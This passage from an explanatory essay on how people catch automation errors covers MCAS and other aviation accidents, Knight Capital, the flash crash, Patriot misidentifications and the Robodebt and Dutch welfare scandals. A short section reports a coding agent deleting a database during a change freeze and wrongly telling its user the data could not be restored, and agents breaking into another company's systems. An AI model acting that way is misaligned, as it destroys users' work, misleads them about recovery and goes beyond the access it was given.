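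Experiments usually vary one or two factors at a time, so the parts of the formula have much better support than the whole.

| Interaction | State of the evidence |
|---|---|
| People catch a smaller share of errors when errors are rare | Tested, including with radiologists at work |
| People catch more errors when they have more time | Tested with drivers, and with plant crews in simulators |
| More automation makes its breakdowns harder to handle | Tested mostly with students, disputed for experts |
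| People catch more errors when more is at stake | Tested, with mixed results |
| Checkers fail on the same cases as the system they check | Tested for programs and AI models, mostly assumed for people who review AI |
| A long list does more harm when time is short | Follows from arithmetic if comparing takes time, but the crossing point is assumed |
| Stakes, options and time act together as the formula implies | Assumed |

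The last row would take a long time to test. Two levels each of stakes, options and time make eight combinations. If the system is wrong 1 percent of the time and researchers want 100 errors in each combination, participants would have to judge 80,000 decisions, which would take more than 1,300 hours at a minute each. Planting more errors would save time but change the result, because people catch a larger share of errors when errors are common.

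## What do aviation accidents and rescues show?

In real emergencies, the stakes, the options and the time available all vary at once, unlike in most experiments. Airliners also record flight data and cockpit voices, so investigators can often tell to the second when a fault appeared and when somebody responded.

### How Boeing graded a fault in the 737 MAX

The Boeing 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they push the nose up. Boeing countered this with the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which lowers the nose by moving the stabiliser, the small horizontal wing at the tail. *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019), a report by the US accident investigation agency, the NTSB, describes the original design. MCAS acted when pilots were flying by hand with the flaps retracted and a sensor reading indicated that the wing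 was meeting the air at too steep an angle. Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with switches on the control wheel, but if the sensor reading stayed high, MCAS moved the stabiliser again five seconds after they released the switches.

One broken sensor could therefore cause the same fault repeatedly. To stop it, the pilots had to use two cutout switches to turn off the electric motor that moves the stabiliser, then adjust the stabiliser by hand.

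Boeing classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as "major", the second-lowest of the four severity classes for aircraft failures. It tested this judgement in a simulator, where pilots had to deal with a stabiliser that moved on its own. They saw a wheel beside them turn, felt the controls get heavier and watched the nose drop. Boeing didn't simulate a broken sensor, which would have set off other warnings too. On the accident flights, the captain's control column shook to warn that the aircraft was about to lose lift, and alerts showed that the two pilots' airspeed and altitude readings disagreed.

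Boeing also assumed that pilots would recognise the problem easily, counter it with normal movements of the controls, act immediately to remove the extra force and follow a memorised procedure. The NTSB says these assumptions were consistent with FAA rules and guidance, and that Boeing used them for all its models. Indonesia's investigators found that the expected response time was three seconds, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. That is short even for a simple reaction, since 42 percent of drivers take longer in the basic lognormal example.

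As a major failure, an unwanted activation could occur up to once in 100,000 flight hours, against once in a billion for a catastrophic one. If a wrong response can turn a major failure into a crash, the crash stays within the catastrophic limit only if

(1 / 100,000) × P(wrong response) ≤ 1 / 1,000,000,000,

which means that at most one crew in 10,000 may get it wrong. To show this by testing alone, with 95 percent confidence, Boeing would have needed about 30,000 simulated failures without a single mistake. Aircraft makers can't run tests on that scale, so they have to rely on assumptions about pilots, and a wrong assumption can make the whole calculation worthless.

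### Three crews with the same fault

On 28 October 2018, a Lion Air crew took off in a 737 MAX whose left angle-of-attack sensor read about 20 degrees higher than the right one. After several automatic nose-down movements, the captain noticed the pattern and used the cutout switches to turn off the stabiliser motor. When he turned it back on, the problem returned almost at once, so he turned it off again. The crew worked through three checklists and flew to Jakarta, moving the stabiliser by hand.

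Another crew took off in the same aircraft the next morning, with the same difference between the sensor readings. The captain's column began to shake during take-off, and the first officer asked air traffic control for the aircraft's altitude and speed. When the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose for ten seconds. The crew corrected this, and about five seconds later MCAS acted again. They then extended the flaps, which kept MCAS inactive, but retracted them almost two minutes later. Over the next six minutes MCAS acted more than 20 times. The captain kept pulling the nose back up while the first officer looked for the right checklist, which took four minutes to find, according to AVweb's *Faulty Design, Weak Pilot Training and Maintenance Lapses Caused 737 MAX Crash*. The first officer then took the controls, and within seconds the aircraft began its final dive, according to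 the aviation website AirInsight. All 189 people on board died.

Both Lion Air crews took about eight seconds to respond at first, according to NDTV's *Indonesia's Lion Air Crash Report Recommends Redesign, Better Pilot Training*. So the slow first reaction can't explain why only one of them landed. The captain on the first flight worked out that the moving stabiliser was the urgent problem, and an off-duty pilot in the cockpit was available to help. The second crew faced several alarming symptoms and didn't find the procedure that would have ended the cycle.

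Because MCAS activated repeatedly, small errors in countering it added up. Suppose each activation moves the stabiliser by 2.5 degrees. A pilot who fully reverses each movement can go on indefinitely, but if he moves the stabiliser back by only 2 degrees each time, after five activations it is as far out of position as if he had ignored one completely. The NTSB found that the second crew had countered MCAS fully until the last few movements.

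After this accident, the FAA ordered an addition to the flight manual describing the symptoms and instructing pilots to use the cutout switches and leave them off. The crew of Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 apparently tried to do this on 10 March 2019, when their left sensor read about 59 degrees higher than the right. They partly corrected the first automatic movement, countered the second, discussed the cutout switches and turned the motor off. But the stabiliser was still pointing the nose down, so they had to keep pulling on the controls to stay level. About 32 seconds before impact, the recorder registered two short electric adjustments, which suggests the motor was on again. Five seconds later, MCAS pushed the nose down once more, and 157 people died. The two fatal flights lasted 13 and six minutes, according to *Human error, lax reporting and MCAS all contributed to fatal Boeing crash*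 (Wagman, 2019).

This crew identified the right switches within minutes but needed to move the stabiliser back to its normal position before cutting the power. Designers who ask only how quickly pilots will begin to respond can miss an error like this.

### Who may assume what about pilots?

The NTSB concluded that Boeing hadn't properly considered how several alerts at once would affect pilots' responses. Its chairman, Robert Sumwalt, said the crews hadn't reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed, according to AIN's *Test Assumptions Faulty During 737 Max Design, Says NTSB* (2019). The NTSB recommended that the FAA make manufacturers consider every alert that might accompany a failure, develop better methods for checking assumptions about pilots, and require systems that direct pilots to the most urgent action. A joint study by the FAA and the industry had already warned in 2002 that nobody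 had a method for estimating how likely pilots were to make a mistake with a particular design.

In 2020 the US Congress required airliners certified after the end of 2022 to have alerting systems that help pilots prioritise. It later exempted two versions of the MAX still awaiting approval, but made Boeing add another source of information about the wing's angle and a way to silence false stall warnings. In 2024 the FAA adopted a rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. Whether that rule applies still depends on how the manufacturer classes the failure, and a failure isn't classed as catastrophic if engineers assume that pilots will always cope with it.

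### Air France 447

On 1 June 2009, ice probably blocked the speed probes of an Airbus A330 crossing the Atlantic at night. The autopilot disconnected, and one of the two co-pilots took the controls while the captain was out of the cockpit on a rest break. The French investigators' *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (BEA, 2012) gives these times.

| Time after the autopilot disconnected | What happened |
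|---|---|
| 0 seconds | The co-pilot took over and soon pulled the nose up |
| 5 to 8 seconds | A stall warning sounded twice, briefly |
| 11 seconds | The other co-pilot said that they had lost the speeds |
| 46 seconds | The stall warning began to sound continuously |
| 1 minute 37 seconds | The captain returned, and the warning stopped shortly afterwards |
| 4 minutes 23 seconds | The aircraft hit the sea |

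A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses much of its lift. Pilots recover by lowering the nose. The co-pilot mostly kept pulling it up, so the aircraft climbed from 35,000 to about 38,000 feet, lost speed and fell, killing all 228 people on board.

The initial fault was brief and fairly harmless. The left-hand display showed the wrong speed for only 29 seconds. In a simulation without the co-pilot's inputs, the aircraft gradually rolled to one side but hardly changed altitude. The crew could not have known this at the time, and the displays made it harder to find out.

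The aircraft's computers had detected that the measured speeds were inconsistent, but the message screen listed only the consequences, such as the loss of automatic thrust, and didn't identify the speed readings as the cause. The screen had room for seven lines, and its contents changed quickly as new messages arrived. An altitude alert also sounded for 34 of the first 46 seconds. The BEA thinks the noise may have kept the pilots from registering the stall warning.

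Two other cues were misleading. Bars on the main display, which show a pilot where to steer, disappeared and then came back, at times indicating that the nose should be raised. The co-pilot may have defaulted to following them, like the pilots in the flight-planning experiments who went back to the computer's route. The stall warning also stopped when the aircraft was most deeply stalled, because the computers treated the sensor readings as invalid when the measured speed was very low. When the co-pilot later lowered the nose, the readings became valid and the warning started again. A crew that judged its actions by the alarm would have concluded that lowering the nose was wrong, when it was the correct response to the stall.

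The crew had much less than 4 minutes and 23 seconds to save the aircraft. Within about two minutes, the wing met the air at an angle of around 40 degrees. By then, according to the BEA, only an extremely determined crew that understood the situation might have recovered. The captain came back perhaps 20 seconds before that point and had not seen the events leading up to it.

The pilots' training hadn't prepared them for the handover. They had practised stalls at low altitude in simulator exercises where they expected the warning, and had had little chance to fly by hand at high altitude. This is an unusually pure case of the out-of-the-loop problem, because the automation had done the whole task until the moment it disconnected.

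### Qantas 32

On 4 November 2010, an engine on a Qantas Airbus A380 carrying 469 people burst about four minutes after take-off from Singapore. Pieces of a turbine disc went through the left wing and cut bundles of wiring, damaging about 650 wires, according to the Flight Safety Foundation. Australian Aviation's *ATSB highlight’s QF32 crew’s “professional” response* notes that the screen filled with warnings, by some accounts more than 50.

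Many of the warnings were about real damage to the hydraulics, electrical power, flight controls and other engines. The crew also lacked some feedback. They tried to discharge both of the damaged engine's fire extinguishers but never got confirmation that either had worked.

*In-flight uncontained engine failure* (2013), a report by Australia's transport investigators, the ATSB, says the crew discussed going straight back, climbing or circling. They could still control the aircraft and had plenty of fuel, so they decided to circle near the airport and told air traffic control that they needed about 30 minutes to work through the messages. The work took about 50 minutes. The captain flew while the first officer carried out the procedures, and three other pilots, on board for relief and training checks, helped. The crew kept reviewing the decision to stay in the air.

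If the Air France crew had handled about one message a minute, they would have dealt with four before the aircraft hit the sea. The Qantas crew had far more to check, but their aircraft was stable, so they could take the messages in order.

They also had time to catch a bad answer from a computer. The extra pilots used a laptop program to calculate how much runway the aircraft needed, entering its maximum landing weight and nine failed systems. The program gave no result, because it added a safety margin for each failure and the total exceeded the length of the runway. Although the aircraft was 41 tonnes heavier than the weight they had entered, when they entered its real weight the program applied the margin only once and calculated that they could stop with 100 metres to spare. A crew in a hurry might have accepted the lack of a result and looked for another airport.

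The aircraft landed safely about an hour and three-quarters after the engine burst. It was still in danger because fuel was leaking near hot brakes and one engine wouldn't shut down. The captain kept the passengers on board until they could leave by stairs, because people often get hurt on emergency slides. Emergency crews stopped the engine with firefighting foam about three hours after landing.

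### Seconds to avoid another aircraft

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) leaves pilots much less time. It detects other aircraft by their radio signals and warns pilots about traffic that may come too close. If the danger continues, it gives a vertical instruction such as "climb" or "descend", usually between 15 and 35 seconds before the aircraft would be closest. When both aircraft have the system, the units coordinate so that one aircraft climbs and the other descends.

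The designers assumed that pilots would respond to the first instruction within five seconds, and within two and a half seconds if TCAS later strengthened or reversed it. An aircraft that starts level, and then climbs at speed *v* after a delay of *d* seconds, gains a height of about

*h* = *v*(*t* − *d*) − *v*² / (2*a*),

where *t* is the time between the instruction and the closest point, and *a* is the acceleration as the pilot pulls up. TCAS assumes a climb of 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second, and an acceleration of a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared. With 25 seconds' notice, a pilot who responds after five seconds gains about 460 feet. One who takes ten seconds gains about 335 feet. Each second of delay costs 25 feet, so a slow response reduces the separation but doesn't remove it.

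Pilots often respond more slowly or weakly than this. In 2007, James Kuchar and Ann Drumm of MIT's Lincoln Laboratory reported on radar recordings of aircraft near Boston that had been told to climb. Only 13 percent met the assumptions about delay and climb speed, while 63 percent went the right way but too slowly or gently, and 24 percent went the wrong way. Some of the pilots who went the wrong way could probably see the other aircraft and judged that they were safe. Even so, if one aircraft goes the wrong way, both may end up moving in the same direction, and if both do, they lose the benefit of coordination.

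### Opposite orders over Überlingen

That happened near Überlingen in southern Germany on the night of 1 July 2002. A Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft were flying on crossing paths at 36,000 feet. German investigators reconstructed the last 50 seconds.

| Time before the collision | What happened |
|---|---|
| 50 seconds | TCAS warned both crews about nearby traffic |
| 43 seconds | The controller told the Tupolev to descend |
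| 36 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend |
| 29 seconds | The controller repeated the order to descend |
| 22 seconds | TCAS told the Boeing to descend faster |
| 8 seconds | TCAS told the Tupolev to climb faster |

The Boeing's crew descended almost at once, as their collision avoidance system (TCAS) instructed. The Tupolev's crew followed the controller instead and also descended. The two aircraft collided, killing all 71 people on board.

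With 36 seconds' notice and a five-second delay, the formula gives the Tupolev a climb of about 735 feet, while the Boeing would have been descending away from it, so the crew had enough time. They needed a rule for choosing between climbing and descending, but international guidance at the time was incomplete and partly contradictory. One pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, and another replied that the controller was guiding them down.

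The controller didn't know what TCAS had told either crew. He was working alone at two screens while a colleague rested, and technicians doing maintenance had switched off the main telephone system and part of the ground-based warning system. Controllers in another centre saw the danger but couldn't reach him by phone. After repeating his order, he thought he had solved the problem and turned to another aircraft.

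International rules now clearly require pilots to follow TCAS when it conflicts with a controller. This makes sense because the two TCAS units coordinate their instructions every second, while a controller works from an older radar picture and has to give instructions by voice. But an automated system isn't always the better source, and the Lion Air crews should have distrusted theirs. The TCAS rule works because it lets each crew predict what the other will do when they can't talk to each other.

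### Fighters that pull up by themselves

In 2014 the US Air Force began to equip F-16 fighters with the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which takes control without waiting for the pilot. The system compares the aircraft's path with a stored map of the terrain and keeps calculating whether an immediate recovery would still clear the ground. When the margin is nearly gone, it rolls the wings level and pulls up hard, then gives control back. The pilot can override it.

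Fighter pilots sometimes fly into the ground because they are looking at a target or have lost track of which way is up. They can also pass out in a tight turn, which drains blood from the brain. A warning can't help an unconscious pilot, who needs more time to respond than is available. In 2016 a student pilot passed out in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft went into a supersonic dive. His instructor shouted at him to recover, but an automatic system pulled the aircraft out of the dive.

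A recovery system that acts without the pilot also produces fewer false alarms. If an aircraft is diving at 600 feet per second, a warning that gives the pilot five seconds to respond has to come 3,000 feet higher than an automatic recovery. Pilots who dive on purpose would hear the warning constantly and learn to ignore it, a dilemma that Dekker and Woods described for air traffic controllers. An automatic system can respond almost instantly, so it can wait until nearly every activation is justified.

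By 2019 the system had been credited with saving seven F-16s and eight pilots, and later counts are higher. These counts depend on judging that the aircraft would otherwise have crashed, which is easy to accept for an unconscious pilot in a steep dive but harder for one who might have pulled up a second later. They also leave out the crashes that the system failed to prevent and any activations that put an aircraft in danger.

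MCAS also moved an aircraft without the pilot's approval, so these saves don't justify automatic action in general. A needless pull-up usually spoils a manoeuvre and ends within seconds, whereas a needless MCAS activation pushed an airliner towards the ground and could do so again five seconds after the pilots corrected it.

### The cases side by side

| Case | Consequence | What the crew had to sort out | Time | Outcome |
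|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lion Air, 28 October 2018 | Everyone on an airliner | Several alerts, with a stabiliser that kept moving | The rest of the flight, once they had used the cutout switches | Safe landing |
| Lion Air, 29 October 2018 | 189 people | The same | 13 minutes after take-off, with only seconds between movements | Crash |
| Ethiopian 302 | 157 people | Similar alerts, then an aircraft still out of balance | Six minutes after take-off | Crash |
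| Air France 447 | 228 people | Changing messages and contradictory cues | One to two minutes of the 4 minutes 23 seconds | Crash |
| Qantas 32 | 469 people | Reportedly over 50 messages | As long as the aircraft stayed controllable | Safe landing |
| Überlingen | 71 people | Two opposite orders | 36 seconds | Collision |
| F-16 over Arizona | One pilot | Nothing, since he was unconscious | Seconds | Automatic recovery |

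The crew with the most messages landed safely and the crew with two conflicting orders didn't, so the number of alerts alone doesn't decide the outcome. The table fits the idea that a crew can manage a lot of information when it has time to go through it, but the Qantas crew also had five pilots and an aircraft that still flew well. Extra people alone don't explain the outcome, because the Tupolev also had five people in the cockpit.

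The table shows that extreme stakes are not enough to make people notice an error. It can't show whether people are more careful when more is at stake, because the stakes hardly vary. Every airliner crew was risking its own life and many others.

The cases also differ in design and training. Indonesia's investigators blamed both for the Lion Air crash, according to DW's *Indonesia blames 'design flaws' for Lion Air crash* (2019). AVweb reports that the first officer had already shown weaknesses in training, including unfamiliarity with standard procedures. The two Lion Air flights are the closest comparison in the table because they involved the same aircraft with the same fault, but they had different crews.

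### The flights that don't become accident files

Investigators mostly study flights that went wrong, and those accident files alone can't show whether a condition common in crashes made them more likely. Suppose automation fails on 10,000 flights, crews save 9,990 of them, and eight of the ten crashes involve several alerts at once. If 80 percent of all the failures involved several alerts, one in 1,000 ended in a crash with or without them, so the alerts made no difference. If only 20 percent did, one in 250 ended in a crash with several alerts and one in 4,000 without, so crashes were 16 times as likely with several alerts.

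The BEA avoided some of this problem by examining 13 other flights on which similar Airbus aircraft had lost reliable speed readings at high altitude. On one of them, a reading stayed wrong for 3 minutes and 20 seconds. Four crews didn't identify the fault correctly, and the investigators found no sign that any crew had carried out the official procedure. All 13 aircraft still stayed within their safe limits.

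The Air France crew's failure to follow the procedure doesn't by itself explain the crash, because the other 13 crews didn't follow it either. A more plausible difference is that the Air France co-pilot kept pulling the nose up. In 2003, pilots of another A330, operated by TAM, also pulled up hard after losing their speed readings, but they pushed the nose down when the stall warning sounded, and their altitude varied by less than 600 feet. The one crash and 13 safe flights can't be used to calculate a failure rate, because the BEA left out events for which it had too little information.

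Crews also correct automation on ordinary flights that are never investigated. For *Operational Use of Flight Path Management Systems* (2013), a working group of US regulators and industry experts reviewed accident files, incident reports and observers' notes from normal flights. It concluded that pilots frequently deal with operational risks before those risks cause harm, and that the aviation system relies on them to do so. This is good evidence against treating pilots mainly as a source of error. It doesn't give the probability that a crew will catch an error, because observers can't count the errors that nobody in the cockpit notices.

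### Knowing how it ended

Hindsight makes the right action look more obvious than it was. After a US Airways aircraft lost both engines to birds in January 2009 and landed on the Hudson River, investigators used simulators to test whether it could have reached an airport. Pilots who knew what was about to happen and turned back towards LaGuardia immediately landed there in seven of 13 attempts. When the investigators added 35 seconds for recognising the problem and deciding what to do, the simulated aircraft crashed.

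A good outcome can be just as misleading. The Qantas crew's decision to circle looks wise because nothing on the aircraft caught fire again. When the crew of Swissair 111 smelled smoke in 1998, they also took time to prepare for a landing, and a hidden fire brought the aircraft down about 20 minutes later. Canadian investigators concluded that even an immediate descent would probably not have saved it. Neither crew could know how much time it had, so the outcomes are weak evidence of which crew judged better.

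Investigators can disagree even when they have the same recordings. Ethiopia's investigators attributed the loss of Flight 302 to MCAS. The NTSB agreed that MCAS was a cause but argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures. Both may be right, because a recovery that is possible for someone who knows the fault can still be unlikely for a crew that has to find it while the control column shakes, the instruments give conflicting readings and the nose keeps dropping.

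## What happens when harm unfolds in seconds, or over years?

Trading software and missile defence are good places to look for automated errors that do their damage before anyone can speak, and welfare agencies for errors that keep doing damage for years. Aviation isn't a useful source for either, since even the longest flight is over within a day.

### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital, a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US shares, lost more than $460 million because of a botched software update. The US Securities and Exchange Commission described that morning's events in its order against the firm, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings.

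Knight's order router split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent them to exchanges until the customer's order was complete. The firm stopped using a router feature called Power Peg in 2003 but left its code on the servers. In 2005 Knight moved the function that counted completed trades, and nobody tested whether Power Peg would still stop once a customer's order was complete.

In late July 2012, a technician installed new code on seven of the router's eight servers and missed the last one. The new code reused the on-off setting that had once started an old program, Power Peg, so on the eighth server that setting still started Power Peg.

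| Time on 1 August | What happened |
|---|---|
| 8:01 a.m. | Knight's systems began to send staff automatic e-mails with the error "Power Peg disabled", 97 of them before the market opened |
| 9:30 a.m. | Trading opened, and the eighth server began sending orders without end |
| Soon afterwards | Senior staff saw a large volume of shares building up in one account |
| During the next 45 minutes | Staff removed the new code from the seven good servers, which then started running Power Peg too |
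| About 10:15 a.m. | Knight stopped the orders |

The router turned 212 customer orders into about 4 million trades, at nearly 1,500 a second. Knight ended up with $3.5 billion of shares it hadn't meant to buy, and had mistakenly sold $3.15 billion of shares.

The first e-mail pointing to the problem went out 89 minutes before the first of these trades, which should have been plenty of time. But Knight hadn't designed the e-mails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. Once trading began, the signs were hard to interpret. The account that was filling up also held shares from other sources. The monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, and it fell behind when trading was heavy.

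That account had a $2 million limit, but Knight hadn't connected the limit to anything that could block an order. If the unwanted positions built up evenly, they passed the limit in less than a second. A person could also have prevented most of the loss by disconnecting the router after ten seconds. Knight would then have held about $25 million in unwanted positions and, at the same ratio of loss to position, lost less than $2 million.

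Knight's staff took 45 minutes because they were trying to find the fault while the router kept trading. Diagnosis is normally part of the required time, but a faulty system can be disconnected before anyone understands the fault. Knight had no rule about when to disconnect, so an employee would have had to cut off customers on a hunch, which is probably why staff looked for a repair instead.

Knight also had a warning the previous October, when it left test data in a live system and lost nearly $7.5 million. It fixed that problem without asking whether other systems could send bad orders. In its settlement with the SEC (2013), Knight agreed to pay $12 million, far less than it had already lost.

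### The flash crash

On 6 May 2010, US share prices collapsed and recovered in about 36 minutes. *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010), a study of the trading records, quotes the official account. At 2:32 p.m. a large investor started a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, worth about $4.1 billion. The program's target was to sell 9 percent of the previous minute's trading volume, regardless of price.

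That rule made the program sell faster as trading volume rose. Much of the extra volume came from high-frequency traders (firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second) passing the same contracts back and forth. According to the official report, in one 14-second stretch they traded more than 27,000 contracts but increased their holdings by only about 200. Kirilenko and colleagues conclude that these firms didn't cause the crash but made it worse.

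By 2:45:28 the futures had fallen 5.1 percent in 13 minutes, and less than 1 percent of the morning's buy orders remained. An automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange then stopped trading in the futures for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied, and over the next 23 minutes it rose 6.4 percent.

The five-second pause was too short for people to work out why the market was collapsing, but it seems to have helped by blocking sales long enough for buyers to return, without anyone having to find the error. The selling program kept running until 2:51, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

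One recovery isn't enough to show that the pause caused it, since the price might have turned anyway. Individual shares offer a rough comparison, because the pause applied only to the futures. Some of those shares went on falling after 2:45. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made over 20,000 trades at prices at least 60 percent away from their 2:40 levels.

The exchanges later cancelled those trades, so the harm from the most extreme prices was mostly reversible. But a small investor who sold at 59 percent below the earlier price got nothing back.

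### One minute to identify a missile

On the night of 22 March 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, a US Army Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The system had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, and showed it heading straight for the battery. The battery's crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004).

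If the crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed. But if they believed the display, they would have thought waiting put their own lives at risk, and the Army had trained them to react quickly and trust the system.

They also had very little to check the display against. The battery got no reply when it signaled the Tornado to identify itself, most likely because the aircraft's transponder had lost power, and the cockpit might not have displayed that failure. The battery hadn't loaded the codes for a second identification method. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew couldn't see the wider airspace. A second minute might therefore have helped only because the aircraft would have kept moving.

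Less than two weeks later, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. This time the system had classified the aircraft as a ballistic missile. *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (Hawley, 2007) counts 11 engagements by US Patriot units in the war, nine against real missiles and these two against friendly aircraft.

The system rarely engaged friendly aircraft, even though 18 percent of its engagements were mistakes. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 missions, according to the Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the Pentagon, so two wrongful engagements amount to about one per 20,000 friendly flights. The share of mistakes was high because real missiles were so rare. The system also did its main job well, since none of the nine missiles caused any damage or deaths.

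Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) report in *AI Safety and Automation Bias* that in at least some of the incidents, a person had to approve the engagement and did. Hawley argues that the operators mostly did what the Army had taught them. Earlier tests had shown that the system sometimes misclassified aircraft, but that information didn't reach operator training, which concentrated on routine drills. According to an Army briefing quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), officers had spent 12 years training mainly against ballistic missiles, and some of their skills in tracking everything else in the air had weakened.

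The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control. That might help, but operators can also make deadly mistakes. The US Navy trains crews of its similar Aegis system to rely more on their own judgement. In 1988, the crew of the USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner while fighting Iranian boats, killing nearly 300 people. Kahn and colleagues point out that Aegis had correctly shown the aircraft climbing, but the crew reported that it was descending.

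### A deletion that could be undone

An AI agent can destroy a company's records in seconds. In the incident Ghanem mentions, a Replit coding agent deleted the software investor Jason Lemkin's database during a change freeze in July 2025. The database held records on more than 1,200 executives and nearly as many companies.

Lemkin had no chance to stop the deletion. According to the agent's messages, he also couldn't restore the data, but he tried anyway and it worked. A stored copy meant he could still intervene after the deletion, but a user who believed the agent would have missed that chance. When a system understates a user's options, the error is hard to catch for anyone who relies on that system to explain what went wrong.

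People can also be slow to discover that their own system is responsible. According to OpenAI's technical report, its agents broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, between 11 and 13 July 2026, but OpenAI didn't identify them as the likely source until 20 July.

### Robodebt

Australia's welfare agency pays unemployed people and students according to their income in each fortnight, while the tax office records their annual income. From 2015, in a scheme Australians came to know as Robodebt, the agency compared the two. If they didn't match and the recipient couldn't explain why, it divided the annual income by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight.

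Suppose somebody earns A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims a benefit of A$500 a fortnight for the other half, correctly reporting no income. Averaging the year's earnings makes this person's income appear to be A$1,000 in every fortnight. If the benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100, the person seems to have been entitled to only A$50 a fortnight. The agency demands the other A$450 for each of the 13 fortnights, a total of A$5,850, although the person owes nothing.

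In 2021 the Federal Court of Australia found that the government's Robodebt scheme had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and had collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. The average demand was about A$4,100. The government had stopped relying on income averaging alone to calculate debts in November 2019, more than four years after the scheme began. It refunded the money, paid A$112 million in compensation, and agreed in 2025 to pay another A$475 million.

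A refund doesn't reverse every harm. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in 2023, heard from the mothers of two young men who had killed themselves after receiving debt demands.

Knight lost about $10 million a minute. Robodebt collected only about A$320 a minute, but it ran long enough to take more in total, even after converting the currency. Knight was losing its own money, so it had a strong reason to stop, whereas the Australian government was collecting money from people who were often poor.

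### Fast decisions with slow harm

A decision made in a second can do harm for years, so it helps to separate several kinds of speed. *Decision Time* (Susser, 2022) distinguishes duration (how long a judgement takes), timing (when the system judges or intervenes), frequency (how often it does so) and lived time (how people experience the speed of the process).

| | Knight Capital | Robodebt |
|---|---|---|
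| Duration | A fraction of a second | A quick calculation, after a wait for the recipient's reply |
| Timing | As each order arrived | Often years after the recipient had earned the money |
| Frequency | Nearly 1,500 trades a second | Up to 20,000 reviews a week, compared with about 20,000 a year before automation |
| Lived time | Less than an hour of confusion | Months or years of letters, phone queues and repayments |

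Susser's categories describe how a decision is made and experienced. None of them measures how fast the harm grows, though lived time comes closest. An official who looked only at duration would conclude that Robodebt was efficient, because it produced a debt much faster than a staff member would have.

Susser describes a related problem, displacement, in which a faster decision may only move the work to a later stage, such as an appeal. Before automation, Australian staff could check a suspicious case with the employer. The automated scheme left that work to recipients, and later to tribunals, courts and the people who processed the refunds.

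The choice of what to measure can hide such harm. Susser cites Virginia Eubanks's account of an automated welfare system in Indiana, where the contract treated call-centre response time as a key performance measure but not the accuracy of eligibility decisions. Closing a case too early would have made the figures look better.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, the tax authority pays parents an advance towards the cost of childcare and checks later whether they were entitled to it. For years, if parents couldn't prove that they had paid their full share of the cost, the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit. A family that had received €10,000 and couldn't account for €200 might have to repay all €10,000.

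Many families faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Some lost jobs or homes, because parents who can't pay for childcare often can't work. The authority also refused affordable payment plans to parents it accused of intent or gross negligence. The government has since recognised about 40,000 parents as victims and set a minimum payment of €30,000 each, or at least €1.2 billion in total.

A parliamentary committee concluded in its December 2020 report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, that the authorities had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised parliament and the administrative courts as well as the tax authority. The cabinet resigned the next month.

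The timing was different from Robodebt's. In a well-known group of cases from 2014, the authority suspected a childminding agency of fraud and stopped payments to hundreds of its customers before establishing whether they had done anything wrong. These parents had to pay the full cost of childcare while they disputed whether they were entitled to help.

### Why years weren't enough

Robodebt ran for years, but in its early version each recipient had only 21 days to respond to the first letter. By law the agency had to prove that a debt existed, but in practice recipients had to disprove it with payslips or bank statements from years earlier. If they didn't respond, the agency used their average income to calculate the debt. This resembles level 6 on the ten-level scale of automation, at which the computer acts unless somebody objects in time.

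Waiting made the evidence harder to find, because employers close and people throw payslips away. Suppose that documents typically take ten days to collect for a recent job and 30 for an old one, with the same spread as the response times in earlier examples. About 7 percent of people would miss a 21-day deadline for the recent job, compared with 76 percent for the old one.

Dutch parents had six weeks to object to a decision. The authority often didn't tell them which document was missing, so they could send a thick folder on time and still fail. Some then waited more than a year for an answer while the debt remained. Courts upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019, when the country's highest administrative court changed its interpretation of the law.

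The governments had years in which to act, and several clear warnings.

| Year | Warning | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| 2014 | Government lawyers in Australia advised that averaging didn't fit the law | The scheme went ahead in 2015 |
| 2017 | An Australian tribunal ruled that an average couldn't prove a debt | The agency didn't appeal, and continued to use averages |
| 2017 | A lawyer at the Dutch tax authority wrote that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents | Managers didn't follow the advice |
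| 2017 | The Dutch national ombudsman criticised the treatment of 232 families | Most victims waited until at least 2020 for compensation |
| 2018 | An outside law firm's draft advice found averaging unlawful | Australian officials never had the advice finalised |

A warning helps only if it reaches someone who can correct the error and wants to. The Australian tribunal could cancel one person's debt but couldn't end the scheme. It didn't publish its decisions at that level, so other recipients couldn't easily learn that the same argument had worked. An appeal by the agency would have produced a more prominent ruling, so officials who wanted to keep the scheme had a reason not to appeal when they lost.

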